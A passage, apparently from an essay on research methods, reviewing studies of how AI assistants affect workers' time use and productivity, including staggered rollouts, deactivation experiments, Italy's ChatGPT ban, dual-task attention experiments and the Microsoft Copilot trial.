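In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) did a similar calculation without a random offer. They used American households' browsing habits from before ChatGPT's release to predict which of them would adopt it. They estimated that adoption substantially increased leisure browsing on home devices and left time on productive digital tasks unchanged. But households with different habits before ChatGPT might have changed their browsing in different ways afterwards for other reasons. A random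 offer avoids this problem, though spillovers can still bias the estimate.

### Comparing early and late adopters

Large employers often introduce software one team at a time, so researchers can compare teams that already have an AI assistant with teams still waiting for it. Managers are more likely to accept this staggered rollout than a permanent control group, because every team eventually gets the assistant.

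Teams differ to begin with, so researchers usually compare changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose early teams go from 30 to 26 hours of paperwork a week while waiting teams go from 32 to 31. The estimated saving is 3 hours, because the early teams' time fell by 4 hours and would presumably have fallen by 1 anyway.

Comparing teams that get the assistant early with teams that get it later assumes that both groups' hours would have followed the same trend without it. Choosing the order of teams at random would justify this assumption, but managers often choose the order themselves. If they start with the teams that are having their worst month, those teams' hours would probably have fallen anyway, and the estimate of hours saved will be too high. Researchers can check whether the early and late teams' hours were already diverging before the rollout. They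 can also run a placebo test, which repeats the analysis with a false start date and should find no effect.

Teams still waiting for the assistant can also cause problems. Some people save up work for it, as they might in a crossover trial. Others already use AI through personal accounts, so the official launch may raise use only from 60% to 80%. The rollout then works as an encouragement design and needs the same very large sample.

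A less obvious mistake is to compare teams that have just started using the assistant with teams that already had it. Suppose the assistant saves each team 3 hours at first and 5 after some practice. If a late team's time falls by 3 hours while an early team's falls by another 2, the comparison puts the saving at only 1 hour.

Cruces and colleagues cite probably the best-known AI rollout, in which Brynjolfsson and co-authors studied 5,172 customer-support agents. The assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average and by 30 to 34% among novices. That rollout began before ChatGPT existed, so agents still waiting for the assistant had no obvious substitute. If a firm repeated it today, the comparison would be much less clean because waiting agents could use ChatGPT. The comparison also ends once the last team gets the assistant, so a six-month rollout can't measure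 a loss of skill that takes two years to appear.

### Paying people to stop

Researchers studying social media faced the same shortage of non-users years earlier, and some paid users to quit for a while. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much money each would want to deactivate their account for four weeks. About 61% would do it for less than $102. The researchers paid a random part of that group to deactivate and used the rest as controls. More than 90% of those paid to stay away did so.

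Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They also spent less time online outside Facebook. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, while their knowledge of the news fell by about 0.19. They continued to use Facebook less after the experiment ended.

Researchers running a single-task trial might have asked people to find out about the election with or without Facebook, and would probably have concluded that Facebook helps. They would have missed the time that people off Facebook spent visiting friends and watching television. When researchers remove a whole product for a month, people change how they spend their days, and a time-use survey can pick up substitutions that nobody thought to test for.

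The results apply only to people who will stop using the product for the payment offered, and here 39% wanted more. The method also assumes that a few weeks without the product resemble a life without it. Each participant left Facebook while most of their friends stayed, which is different from everyone leaving together.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or, in the control group, for one day. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and be willing to stop for $40 a week. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Having both groups abstain, an idea adapted from Allcott, Gentzkow and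 colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, makes controls less likely to drop out and treated participants less likely to give the answers they think the researchers want.

The people who gave up AI for two weeks saw others in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and became less lonely (by 0.10). The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they could use AI again. In 7.7% of written responses, participants described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Friends and colleagues presumably spent time giving that help, but the study did not measure the effect on them.

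The effect on loneliness is small and based on reports from people who knew they had given up AI. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the abstention period, compared with 74% of controls, perhaps because the two-week group stood to earn $80 for abstaining and the controls $5.71. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for this difference and got similar estimates. About 19% of the two-week participants who finished had used AI at least once when they were supposed to abstain, which probably makes the estimated effects a little too small.

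Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in time spent working and concluded that the extra social contact did not come at the expense of work. Their data support this for hours worked, although the published p-value is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.20 standard deviations to a rise of 0.11. They did not measure output. Someone who works her usual eight hours without AI may well get less done, so a study of the net effect would also need to record what people finished.

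### Sudden bans

Governments sometimes block an AI product across a whole country, which can give researchers a comparison group without the need for volunteers. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned late that month. Two economists compared programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries, using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

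Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) released their first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, within three weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban. It covered over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a new software version fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. However, only 2.4% of these users made a release on a typical day, and broader measures of output showed no significant change.

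The second version replaced the first and reached a different conclusion. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain and used different measures of output. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of work, apart from a fall in the number of users closing issues, which are mostly bug reports and requests. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been holding these users back with faulty code or distracting them.

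A separate analysis, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. These studies used different samples and measures, so their estimates don't strictly contradict each other, but we can't treat any of them as the effect of losing ChatGPT.

The ban was also easy to avoid. Italians searched much more for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, and other assistants such as GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard still worked. Many programmers probably weren't using ChatGPT yet. As in an encouragement design, the average effect therefore has to be divided by the share of people whose use changed. The 2024 estimate for all users ranges from 4% less activity to 9% more. If the ban stopped one programmer in ten from using ChatGPT and affected nobody else, the effect on that programmer could be anything from a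 40% loss to a 90% gain.

Difference-in-differences also assumes that nothing else happened to Italian programmers that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky ran placebo tests on the previous weekend and on the week before Easter in 2022, and found no such pattern. They also dropped each comparison country in turn and got similar results. These checks are sensible, but Italy is only one country, and the main comparison covers four working days on each side of the ban.

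A ban on one chatbot would be even less informative now, because people have so many others to switch to.

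## Measuring attention drawn from or released to other tasks

Even with a good comparison group, researchers who score only the assisted task can't tell whether supervising the AI slows down other work, as it did in the ten-task example. A dual-task experiment can detect such effects. Participants get two paid tasks with one shared time limit. The researchers change one task, called the targeted task, leave the other unchanged, and score both.

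### Steering attention towards one task

In *Interventions and Cognitive Spillovers*, Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch (2022) used a laboratory experiment without AI to test what happens when researchers steer people's attention towards one of two tasks. In each of 20 rounds, participants saw a seven-digit number for 10 seconds and had to type it in 30 seconds later. While they held the number in mind, they could work on the targeted task, which was to find the largest of three sums of six numbers each. The computer preselected a random answer, which counted as theirs unless they changed it.

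The control group saw a blank screen and had to hold down a key to see the sums. A second group had the sums on screen throughout. A third group also had the sums on screen throughout, but the computer did not pick an answer for them, so they had to choose.

The control group found the largest sum in 59.9% of rounds, and the two interventions raised this by 10.7 percentage points on average. But the interventions also lowered the share of seven-digit numbers that people recalled correctly, which was 76.0% in the control group, by 2.8 points, or by 3.8 after adjustment for differences between participants. Total earnings did not detectably change. The adjusted effect was zero, give or take about 2% of the most a participant could earn.

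A loss of 3 points can cancel a gain of 11 because the tasks paid different amounts. A correct number earned €0.40, while a correct sum earned only €0.10 in the first sessions. At those rates, the extra correct sums were worth 1.07 cents a round and the forgotten numbers cost 1.12 cents. Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch (2019), in *Passive Choices and Cognitive Spillovers*, reported the first sessions separately, and their results show the same trade:

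| | Controls | Sums always on screen | Sums on screen, no preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums correct | 59.1% | 72.0% | 68.8% |
| Numbers recalled | 77.9% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Earnings per round from sums | 5.9 cents | 7.2 cents | 6.9 cents |
| Earnings per round from numbers | 31.2 cents | 29.3 cents | 29.8 cents |
| Total per round | 37.1 cents | 36.5 cents | 36.7 cents |

If both tasks had paid €0.25 and everyone had behaved the same way, keeping the sums on screen would have raised earnings by about 2 cents a round instead of lowering them by half a cent. People would probably have behaved differently, though. *Cognitive Spillovers* (Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, 2020), the registered plan for later sessions, added versions that paid €0.20 or €0.40 for a sum. Controls offered €0.40 got about 11 percentage points more of the sums right than those offered €0.10. The finding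 that earnings were unchanged therefore depends on what each task paid. Anyone running a dual-task trial should decide what each task is worth before seeing the results, and pay participants accordingly.

The researchers also ran an online version with another 608 people. According to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, participants had 60 seconds a round to find ten hidden pairs of cards, at €0.04 a pair, and to solve one sum problem for €0.20. The two groups differed only in which task was on screen when the round began, and participants could switch tasks with one click. Starting with the sum problem reduced the share of pairs people found by 11.4 percentage points, from 73.3%. They lost about one pair a round, worth 4.6 cents, and would have had to solve the sum problem in an additional 23% of rounds to make up for it. Earnings were unchanged in the laboratory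 version, but that may not be true online.

Bachler, Erhart and Holzknecht (2023), in *Replication Report on Altmann et al. (2022)*, reran the original code, rewrote the analysis in another programming language and tried different control variables. They got the same results, so a coding error is unlikely, but they used the original data, so their report is not a second experiment. The laboratory spillover is the least certain of the main results. Its standard error was 1.7 points before adjustment, so the 2.8-point loss could be due to chance, although the adjusted figure and the online experiment both make that less likely.

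### Making one task easier

An assistant that does part of a user's work may free their attention for other tasks. In *The Double Dividend of Attention-Releasing Policies*, Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch (2024) gave 840 people ten 60-second rounds, each with a memory game and a sum problem worth up to €0.30 apiece. Each sum problem had five options, each with four numbers to add, and the preselected answer was right 20% of the time. For one randomly chosen group, they shortened the sums to two numbers. For another, they kept the long sums but made the preselected answer right 80% of the time, and told participants so.

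| | Controls | Shorter sums | Better preselected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per round from sums | 22.1 cents | 26.8 cents | 26.1 cents |
| Earnings per round from memory game | 18.9 cents | 23.0 cents | 23.1 cents |
| Time on sums | 17.7 seconds | 10.9 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| Rounds in which people ignored the sums | 16% | 8% | 22% |

Performance on the sums, measured by earnings, rose by 21% with shorter sums and 18% with better preselected answers. The memory game was the same for everyone, but performance in it rose by 22% in both groups. A trial that scored only the sums would have found about half of the benefit.

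How much a test of the sums alone would miss depends on who takes part. The sums accounted for 85 to 89% of the extra earnings among the quarter of participants who were worst at them, but only 3% among the best quarter. The best participants already solved nearly every sum, so almost all of their benefit was in the memory game. Ranking people by one of the outcomes exaggerates this contrast somewhat, but the pattern was similar when the researchers ranked them by an intelligence test or by their practice rounds. A single-task trial with experts could easily find no benefit from a tool that helps them a good deal.

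Recording only how long people spent on each task would also have understated the gain in the memory game. Participants with better preselected answers spent 4.6 more seconds on the game and found about 1.4 more pairs, but at the controls' average pace, 4.6 seconds would yield only 0.7 pairs. Players may find the last pairs faster because they have seen most of the cards by then, or they may remember the cards better when they leave the game less often.

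Altmann and colleagues call interventions like these two attention-releasing, because people can do the targeted task with less attention and use the rest elsewhere. Reminders and forced choices are attention-grabbing, because they pull attention towards the targeted task and away from others. The same intervention can do both. Shorter sums released attention on average, but they also led some people to try sums they would otherwise have ignored. In about a fifth of cases, participants gave the sums more attention than they would have without the change.

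Reminders can also crowd out other behaviour in everyday life. *Side Effects of Nudging* (Medina, 2021) studied users of a Brazilian financial management platform. Reminders about upcoming credit card payments cut late fees by 14% but raised overdraft fees by 9%. Users who had overdrawn before paid 5% more in fees overall, while the rest paid 15% less. Attention may not fully explain the rise in overdraft fees, because paying a card bill on time can itself overdraw an account.

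*Does Promoting One Healthy Behavior Detract from Others?* (Trachtman, 2024) describes a field experiment that used messages and incentives to promote meditation and meal logging. Promoting either habit cut completion of the other by 19 to 29%, and money is a less likely explanation for this drop. Interventions with larger effects on the targeted habit did not necessarily reduce the other more, so researchers have to measure the spillover directly because they can't infer it from the main effect.

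### Do people who divide their attention well lose anything?

An economist might object that small shifts in attention hardly matter to someone who already divides it well. Suppose a woman has two hours for a report and her email, and the best split is an hour each. One more minute must then be worth the same on either task, say $2, or she could do better by moving a minute across. Suppose something then draws 5 minutes from her email to the report. Because she does the most useful work on each task first, the report gains slightly less than $10, perhaps $9.50, and her email loses slightly more, perhaps $10.50, so she is only $1 worse off overall.

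Let *V*(*x*) be the total value of her two hours when she spends *x* minutes on the report. At the best split *x*\*, the slope *V*′(*x*\*) is zero, so a shift of *δ* minutes changes the total by about ½*V*″(*x*\*)*δ*², and the loss grows with the square of the shift. In the example, *V*″ is −0.08, so moving 30 minutes would cost her ½ × 0.08 × 30² = $36.

By this argument, a tool that draws attention from other tasks may do little harm, but a single-task trial can still mismeasure its net effect. A trial that valued only the report would show a gain of $9.50, when the tool's net effect was a loss of $1.

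The argument gives more support to single-task trials of tools that release attention. If an assistant saves her 5 minutes without changing the report, those minutes are worth about $10 whatever she spends them on. Researchers who measured both time and quality could estimate the benefit without tracking what she did next, if they knew what a minute was worth to her.

There is some evidence that people divide their attention sensibly. In the 2022 laboratory experiment, controls spent more time on the sums when the sums paid more. In an analysis that Bachler and colleagues reproduced, the researchers also calculated what each control group would have earned at the other groups' rates of pay. If one group had divided its attention badly, it might have earned clearly more by behaving like another group. The largest such gain would have been 1.9% of maximum earnings, which is well within chance.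 Total earnings were also unchanged, which is roughly what the argument implies for a modest shift in attention.

The online experiment fits the argument less well. Someone who knew how she wanted to spend her 60 seconds would have clicked over to the other task, yet the opening screen greatly affected how many pairs people found. Habit is one possible reason.

In *Spillover effects of reminder nudges in complex environments*, Koch, Mønster and Nafziger (2024) found a more lasting effect among 1,542 people playing a computer game that required several different actions. Reminders crowded out some other actions but still raised the total, so crowding out doesn't always mean a net loss. After the reminders stopped, their benefit shrank while the crowding out continued, and the gain in total actions disappeared. People who allocated attention perfectly should have returned to their earlier behavior.

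People can also misjudge how much help they need. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, offered 2,306 people a bonus for completing a survey days or weeks later and asked what they would pay for three reminder emails. When the bonus was $3 or $4, the reminders raised completion by 29 percentage points. Each extra dollar of bonus should therefore have made the reminders worth about 29 cents more, but people were willing to pay only 7 cents more. Across all versions of the offer, they underestimated the effect of reminders by 84%. In a separate experiment, people undervalued an easier version of a counting task, and practice and feedback did not correct the mistake.

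The objection is therefore strongest for small changes to familiar work, where people quickly see how well they are doing on every task. A new AI assistant often changes how someone spends hours of her day, and she may misjudge the results, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

### Does an AI assistant grab attention or release it?

An assistant used for a single task can both free attention for other tasks and draw attention away from them. Participants in Noy and Zhang's study had time left for something else, while programmers in METR's study had to prompt the AI and check its output.

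Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Proactivity*, studied 34 finance professionals who used GPT-4o to value a company. They estimated mental load from the transcripts, separating the difficulty of the material from extraneous load, the effort of dealing with scattered or badly organized information. Sections with more AI-generated content tended to be better, and those with more extraneous load tended to be worse. The negative association with extraneous load was about three times as strong as the one with the material's difficulty. The best predictor of a decline in quality was the model switching to a different part of the task without being asked. Less experienced professionals gained more from the AI's content but did worse when extraneous load was high.

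These results suggest that the same conversation can provide useful material and make that material tiring to use. They don't establish that the load caused the worse work, because a confused professional may both steer the conversation badly and write a poor valuation. Transcripts also give only an indirect estimate of what someone finds demanding.

Making answers shorter won't necessarily solve the problem. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analysed more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money and health, treating repeated requests and requests for clarification as signs of difficulty. Longer answers were not consistently harder. In short answers, more varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated requests, but this association weakened as answers got longer. People had more trouble when comparing options or asking for personal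 analysis than when looking up a simple fact. Counting repeated requests misses the effort of people who struggle through an answer in silence or give up.

The length of an answer can also affect how well people check it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Friedman and co-authors in which people detected faulty reasoning in AI explanations more accurately when the explanations were of medium length than when they were shorter or longer. A trial that counts checking time as time lost should therefore also record how many errors people catch, because otherwise someone who barely checks will look efficient.

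Taking lecture notes is a natural dual task because students have to listen and write at once. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025) had 30 students watch three short lectures, each with a different kind of AI help. One kind supplied finished notes every minute or two, another a brief summary about every 15 seconds, and the third only a transcript. Students could drag any of this into their own notes. They then took a test without their notes.

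Students scored highest with the brief summaries and lowest with the finished notes, although they liked the finished notes best and found they took the least effort. If the finished notes released attention, the students don't seem to have used it to understand the lecture. Deciding what to write down is part of how people learn from a lecture, so an assistant that does this for them may reduce how much they learn. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether finished notes are worse than ordinary note-taking. The researchers also didn't grade the notes, and the finished ones might have been more useful a month later than the students' own.

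None of these three studies paid people for a separate second task or involved several AI agents working in parallel. Agents may free more of a user's attention than a chatbot does because they can work alone for longer. But someone supervising four of them has to remember what each is doing and stop her own work whenever one needs an answer. She might get more done over the day but be too tired to do the last hour's work well.

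### A dual-task trial with AI agents

Researchers could test this by giving people two hours both to write a report from a file of documents and to answer a queue of customer messages. Everyone would answer the messages without AI. For the report, researchers would randomly assign each person no AI, a chatbot, one agent or four agents. They would pay for both tasks at rates announced in advance, based on what each task is worth to an employer. Two further groups would write only the report, one with AI and one without, to show what a single-task trial would have found.

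Suppose an agent raises the value of the report from $40 to $50. If supervising the agent lowers the value of the answered messages from $30 to $24, the net gain is $4. If the agent instead leaves people more time for the messages, and the value of the answered messages rises to $36, the net gain is $16. The report-only groups might show a gain of $10 in both cases.

A few additions would help explain the result:

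- **Planted errors.** The researchers could put some contradictions in the documents, so that the report's score reflects how carefully people check the AI's work.
- **Held notifications.** For a random half of the people with agents, the software could save all questions until the person opens the agent's window. If their message scores are higher, interruptions were part of the problem.
- **A change in pay.** Doubling the rate for messages for some participants would test whether people can move their attention when it becomes more valuable elsewhere.
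- **A final half hour.** Everyone could answer messages with no AI running. Lower scores among people who had supervised four agents would suggest fatigue, and higher scores would suggest that the agents had spared them some effort.

Because tiredness and working habits could carry over, the trial should randomize people, which makes it expensive. The 2022 laboratory experiment had 608 participants, and a similar one would need about 1,500 to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point loss on the second task. Measuring everyone's ability at both tasks beforehand and adjusting for it might reduce this to about 1,000. Detecting a loss as large as the one in the online experiment would take only about 130 people, so a small pilot could at least rule out big effects.

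A shared time limit makes spillovers easy to see, but it also restricts them. In the memory-game experiments, people who saved time on the sums could use it only for the memory game. An office worker who finishes a report early can start another one, take a break or go home.

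## Measuring where saved time goes

To find out where a user's saved time goes, researchers have to follow the user beyond the task, ideally for whole weeks. A week has 168 hours, so if AI takes an hour out of one activity, the other activities must gain an hour in total. Few studies record enough of the week to check that the hours gained match the hours saved.

### Logs, diaries, prompts and payroll

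Suppose an assistant saves a woman an hour of email one day. She spends 25 minutes of it calling a client on her mobile phone and 15 minutes chatting over coffee, and she goes home 20 minutes early. The four usual instruments would record her day very differently.

| Instrument | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Software log | An hour less email, 40 minutes of no activity and an earlier finish |
| Time diary | The call, the early finish and perhaps the coffee, if she remembers them |
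| Five prompts at random moments in an eight-hour day | A 23% chance of catching the call and a 15% chance of catching the coffee |
| Payroll record | No change, because her salary and contracted hours are the same |

None of them shows whether the call was worth making.

Software logs record when people open, edit and close things. They run for months without relying on anyone's memory, but they show time, not the content or value of the work, so ten minutes on a pointless email looks the same as ten minutes on an important one. They also miss paper, conversation and any device that the employer doesn't monitor. AI agents make logs harder to interpret, because someone may not touch the keyboard for half an hour while an agent works for her.

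Time diaries record time at home as well as at work. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the American Time Use Survey, in which each respondent accounts for the previous day in 15-minute steps. After ChatGPT's release, people in occupations more exposed to generative AI worked longer and had less leisure. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week.

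That figure is weak evidence about AI users. The survey covers one day per person, which the researchers multiplied by seven, so it can't track how anyone's hours vary over a week or change from year to year. It also doesn't record who used AI, and the researchers estimated exposure by comparing job descriptions with AI patents. Suppose AI use rose by 20 percentage points more in the more exposed group than in the less exposed one. If only users' hours changed, each extra user would have to work almost 19 more hours a week to account for the figure. Jiang and colleagues argue that AI also lengthens the workday through closer monitoring and stiffer competition, which could affect non-users, but some of the increase probably has other causes.

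Evaluators can prompt people at random moments, usually on their phones, to report what they are doing. The share of prompts that reach someone while she is writing email estimates the share of her time she spends on it. The estimate is imprecise for one person. If she spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on email, 25 prompts will measure that time with a standard error of about 3.5 hours, although an average over several hundred people can be precise. Evaluators can also use prompts to ask about mood, or whether an agent is running in the background. But people ignore prompts when they are busy, which is when evaluators most want an answer, and each prompt interrupts the work being measured.

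Payroll records cover nearly everyone and go back years. They show whether saved time led to shorter paid hours or higher pay, but not what people did during those hours. They also usually miss unpaid work in the evening.

### The Microsoft Copilot trial

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomized trial to follow office workers through their ordinary weeks. It used software logs to study 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting programs, and the firms agreed not to change who had access for six months. Microsoft sells Copilot and employs several of the researchers, and its marketing team recruited the firms.

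Each firm could buy only 300 Copilot licences, so most staff would have gone without one anyway, and nobody had to give up a tool they relied on. The control group could use ChatGPT and similar tools, and a few of its members got Copilot too. Treated workers didn't have to use Copilot. Over 90% tried it at least once, but the average worker used it in only 41% of weeks, and firm averages ranged from 6% to 75%.

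In the newest version of the paper, from November 2025, workers offered a licence spent 1.4 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 12%. Those who used it spent about 2 fewer hours, a fall of 17%. They also worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of tasks people did, and no significant change in time spent in meetings or on writing.

In the May 2025 version, the logs could trace little of the saved time. Workers with a licence spent 1.29 fewer hours a week in Outlook, the email program. They spent 0.08 more hours in meetings, and regular users of Word spent 0.11 more hours writing, but both increases could be due to chance. The remaining 1.1 hours or so may have gone to spreadsheets, phone calls, thinking or rest. Roughly a quarter of the fall in email time came outside regular hours, so some of the saved time may have become free time, unless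 people did other work in the evening instead.

The users don't seem to have neglected their email, since they replied to as many conversations as before. Documents that several people worked on took about 42 fewer hours from creation to completion, out of an average of 288. These are calendar hours, most of which nobody spends writing, so they can't be added to the hours saved on email.

The researchers defined "concentration time" as blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without Outlook activity. It rose by 1.4 hours a week, but this increase is mostly another measure of the fall in email time, so it doesn't show where the saved time went. The logs also don't show whether anyone was concentrating.

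The way the logs define email time matters even more. An Outlook session begins when someone opens an email and continues until 15 minutes pass without another. If a worker opens a two-minute email every ten minutes, the log counts roughly an hour of email for every 12 minutes of reading, but it counts only about 12 minutes if she reads the same six emails in one sitting. Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions, so their measured time would have fallen even if they had read at the same speed. Fewer interruptions are valuable, but an employer shouldn't count all of the 1.4 hours as time freed for other work.

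*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, used a narrower measure, the time people spent reading email. Across 56 firms, it found that this time fell by only 12 minutes a week for everyone offered a licence and by half an hour for those who used it. The savings under the two definitions differ by a factor of seven, partly because the earlier report had a smaller sample and didn't count time spent writing replies.

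### Different versions and many outcomes

The estimates for users also changed between versions of the main paper, although the effect of offering a licence stayed almost the same.

| Version | Workers | Less email per week, everyone offered | Less email per week, users |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 6,000 | 1.4 hours | 3 hours (25%) |
| May 2025 | 7,137 | 1.3 hours | 3.6 hours (31%) |
| November 2025 | 7,137 | 1.4 hours (12%) | 2 hours (17%) |

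The figure for users is a complier effect, meaning the effect on people who became users because they were offered Copilot, so it depends on who counts as a user. In the May version, a user was someone who had Copilot open in at least half of the weeks. The offer raised the share of such people by about 36 percentage points, and dividing the offer's average effect of 1.29 hours by 0.36 gives about 3.6 hours for users.

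This calculation assumes that Copilot did nothing for lighter users. Suppose that of 100 licence holders, 36 use it regularly, 54 use it less often and 10 never use it, and that the group saves 129 hours a week. If the 54 lighter users save nothing, each regular user saves 3.6 hours. If the lighter users save 0.8 hours each, they account for 43 of the 129 hours, and each regular user saves 2.4. Judging by the November figures, the offer raised use by about 70 percentage points, which suggests a broader definition of use that includes many of the lighter users. A reader who sees only "users saved 3.6 hours" or "users saved 2 hours" could easily think the tool had become less useful.

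Measuring a whole week also means testing many outcomes, and some will appear to change by chance. The main results in the May version cover 14 outcomes. If Copilot had affected none of them, and they were independent, there would still be a 51% chance that at least one would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Dillon and colleagues report q-values, which control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results a study declares significant. The basic method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. With 14 tests, a p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.14 if it is the smallest, and is no longer significant. If it is the fifth smallest, it becomes 0.028 and stays significant, because four stronger results suggest that the treatment had some effect. The researchers used a "sharpened"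 version, which also estimates how many of the effects are real and is somewhat less strict. The drops in email time and in email outside regular hours remained clearly significant after the correction. The correction does not account for choices such as how long a session lasts or who counts as a user.

### Danish surveys and payroll records

Logs don't record what people did after closing Outlook, but researchers can ask them in a survey. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. All worked in one of 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including accounting, teaching and software development. Among chatbot users, 85% reported moving saved time to other tasks. About 30% spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. People could give more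 than one answer, and the percentages are shares of users rather than of time saved, so they don't show how an average saved hour was divided.

Some of the other tasks existed only because of AI. Among users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 8% reported entirely new tasks, compared with 17 or 18% of those whose employers promoted chatbots. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported new work, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI. A study that counted only the time users saved would have missed this work.

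Because Statistics Denmark could link the answers to official records, Humlum and Vestergaard also checked whether users' hours or pay had changed. They compared changes among users and non-users from before ChatGPT's release until December 2024. They found no detectable difference in average earnings or recorded hours, and the confidence intervals ruled out effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who reported large productivity gains.

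An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), estimated average time savings of 3% and ruled out effects on earnings and hours larger than 1%. In a 37-hour week, 3% is about 67 minutes. If users had cut their paid hours by that much, the payroll records should have shown it, whether the limit is 1% or the newer version's 2%. But a 2% limit still allows a change of about 44 minutes a week, and people can leave early or work late without it being recorded. Users also chose to use AI, so the comparison is valid only if their hours and pay would otherwise have followed the same trend as those of non-users.

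A Korean survey suggests a different use of the saved time. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) found that 52% of workers used generative AI at work and that it cut working time by 3.8%. Workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job, and output changed by nearly the same amount for those who saved more time as for others. Payroll records could look the same in Korea and Denmark, even though the difference would matter a great deal to an employer. The results may differ partly because the Danish survey covered only highly exposed occupations. People may also be reluctant to report, even to a statistics office, that they spent the saved time on breaks.

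### Reports of faster and longer workdays

The Copilot logs and the Danish records contain no sign that AI lengthened the working week. But Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, concluded that AI made work more intense. From April to December 2025, they studied an American technology company with about 200 employees, which paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. They observed the office two days a week, followed internal communication channels and interviewed more than 40 people.

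Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day. Product managers and designers began writing code, and engineers had to correct their code and coach them. People sent prompts at lunch, during meetings or just before leaving their desks. Some ran several agents at once, or revived tasks they had long put off because AI could work on them in the background. Ranganathan and Ye describe a cycle in which faster work raised expectations, which led people to rely on AI more and attempt more.

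Observation of this kind reveals events that would not have their own category in any log, such as a designer asking an engineer for help with half-finished code. It is much less useful for measuring how much AI changed people's work. The study had no comparison group, and the article gives no figures for hours worked. A growing technology company might have become busier in 2025 even without AI.

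The interviews also suggest that how people are surveyed could affect the results. Ye told Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's business school that people described momentum and new capability while they were using AI, but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. Asking people at random moments might therefore produce more positive answers than surveying them at the end of the month, and both sets of answers could be accurate.

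In *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors employees' computers, compared 10,584 users' activity in the 180 days before and after they began using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104% and time on chat and messaging by 145%. Every category it measured rose by at least 27%.

These figures can't be the effect of AI on an otherwise normal week. If every part of an eight-hour day grew by 27%, the day would last more than ten hours. Yet across all 163,638 employees in ActivTrak's data, the average workday shortened by 9 minutes over two years, to 8 hours 44 minutes in 2025. The 10,584 AI users may have been unusual, but more likely many of them started using AI when something else changed, such as when they took a new role or moved more of their work onto monitored software. Comparing them with similar people who had not yet adopted AI would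 have helped to separate these explanations. ActivTrak made a comparison of that kind for uninterrupted work, which fell by 9% among AI users and hardly changed among non-users, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

A few months later, in the company's *Moving Beyond the Hype*, Altemus (2026) concluded almost the opposite, that deep use of AI shortens the workday. Altemus reported that, among 120,620 ActivTrak users, those who used AI most intensively had an average workday of 6 hours 46 minutes, compared with 7 hours 5 minutes for moderate users. But the intensive users were only 2% of the sample and chose to work that way. They may have different jobs, or spend more time away from the keyboard while agents run.

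### What could reconcile the findings

The tools changed a lot between these studies. In 2023 and 2024, Copilot mostly summarized, searched and drafted, which makes existing work quicker. By 2025, the employees Ranganathan and Ye observed could use AI to do work they had never been trained for. That probably changed the mix of tasks more than email summaries did, so neither the Copilot trial's finding of no new tasks nor its figure of 1.4 hours is a good guide to the effects of current agents.

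The firms differed too. A designer at a 200-person technology company can just start writing code, while one at a large bank or manufacturer may first need permission, training and access to the right systems. In the Copilot trial, participants changed only habits they could alter alone. Few of their coworkers had licences, which limited what teams could change together.

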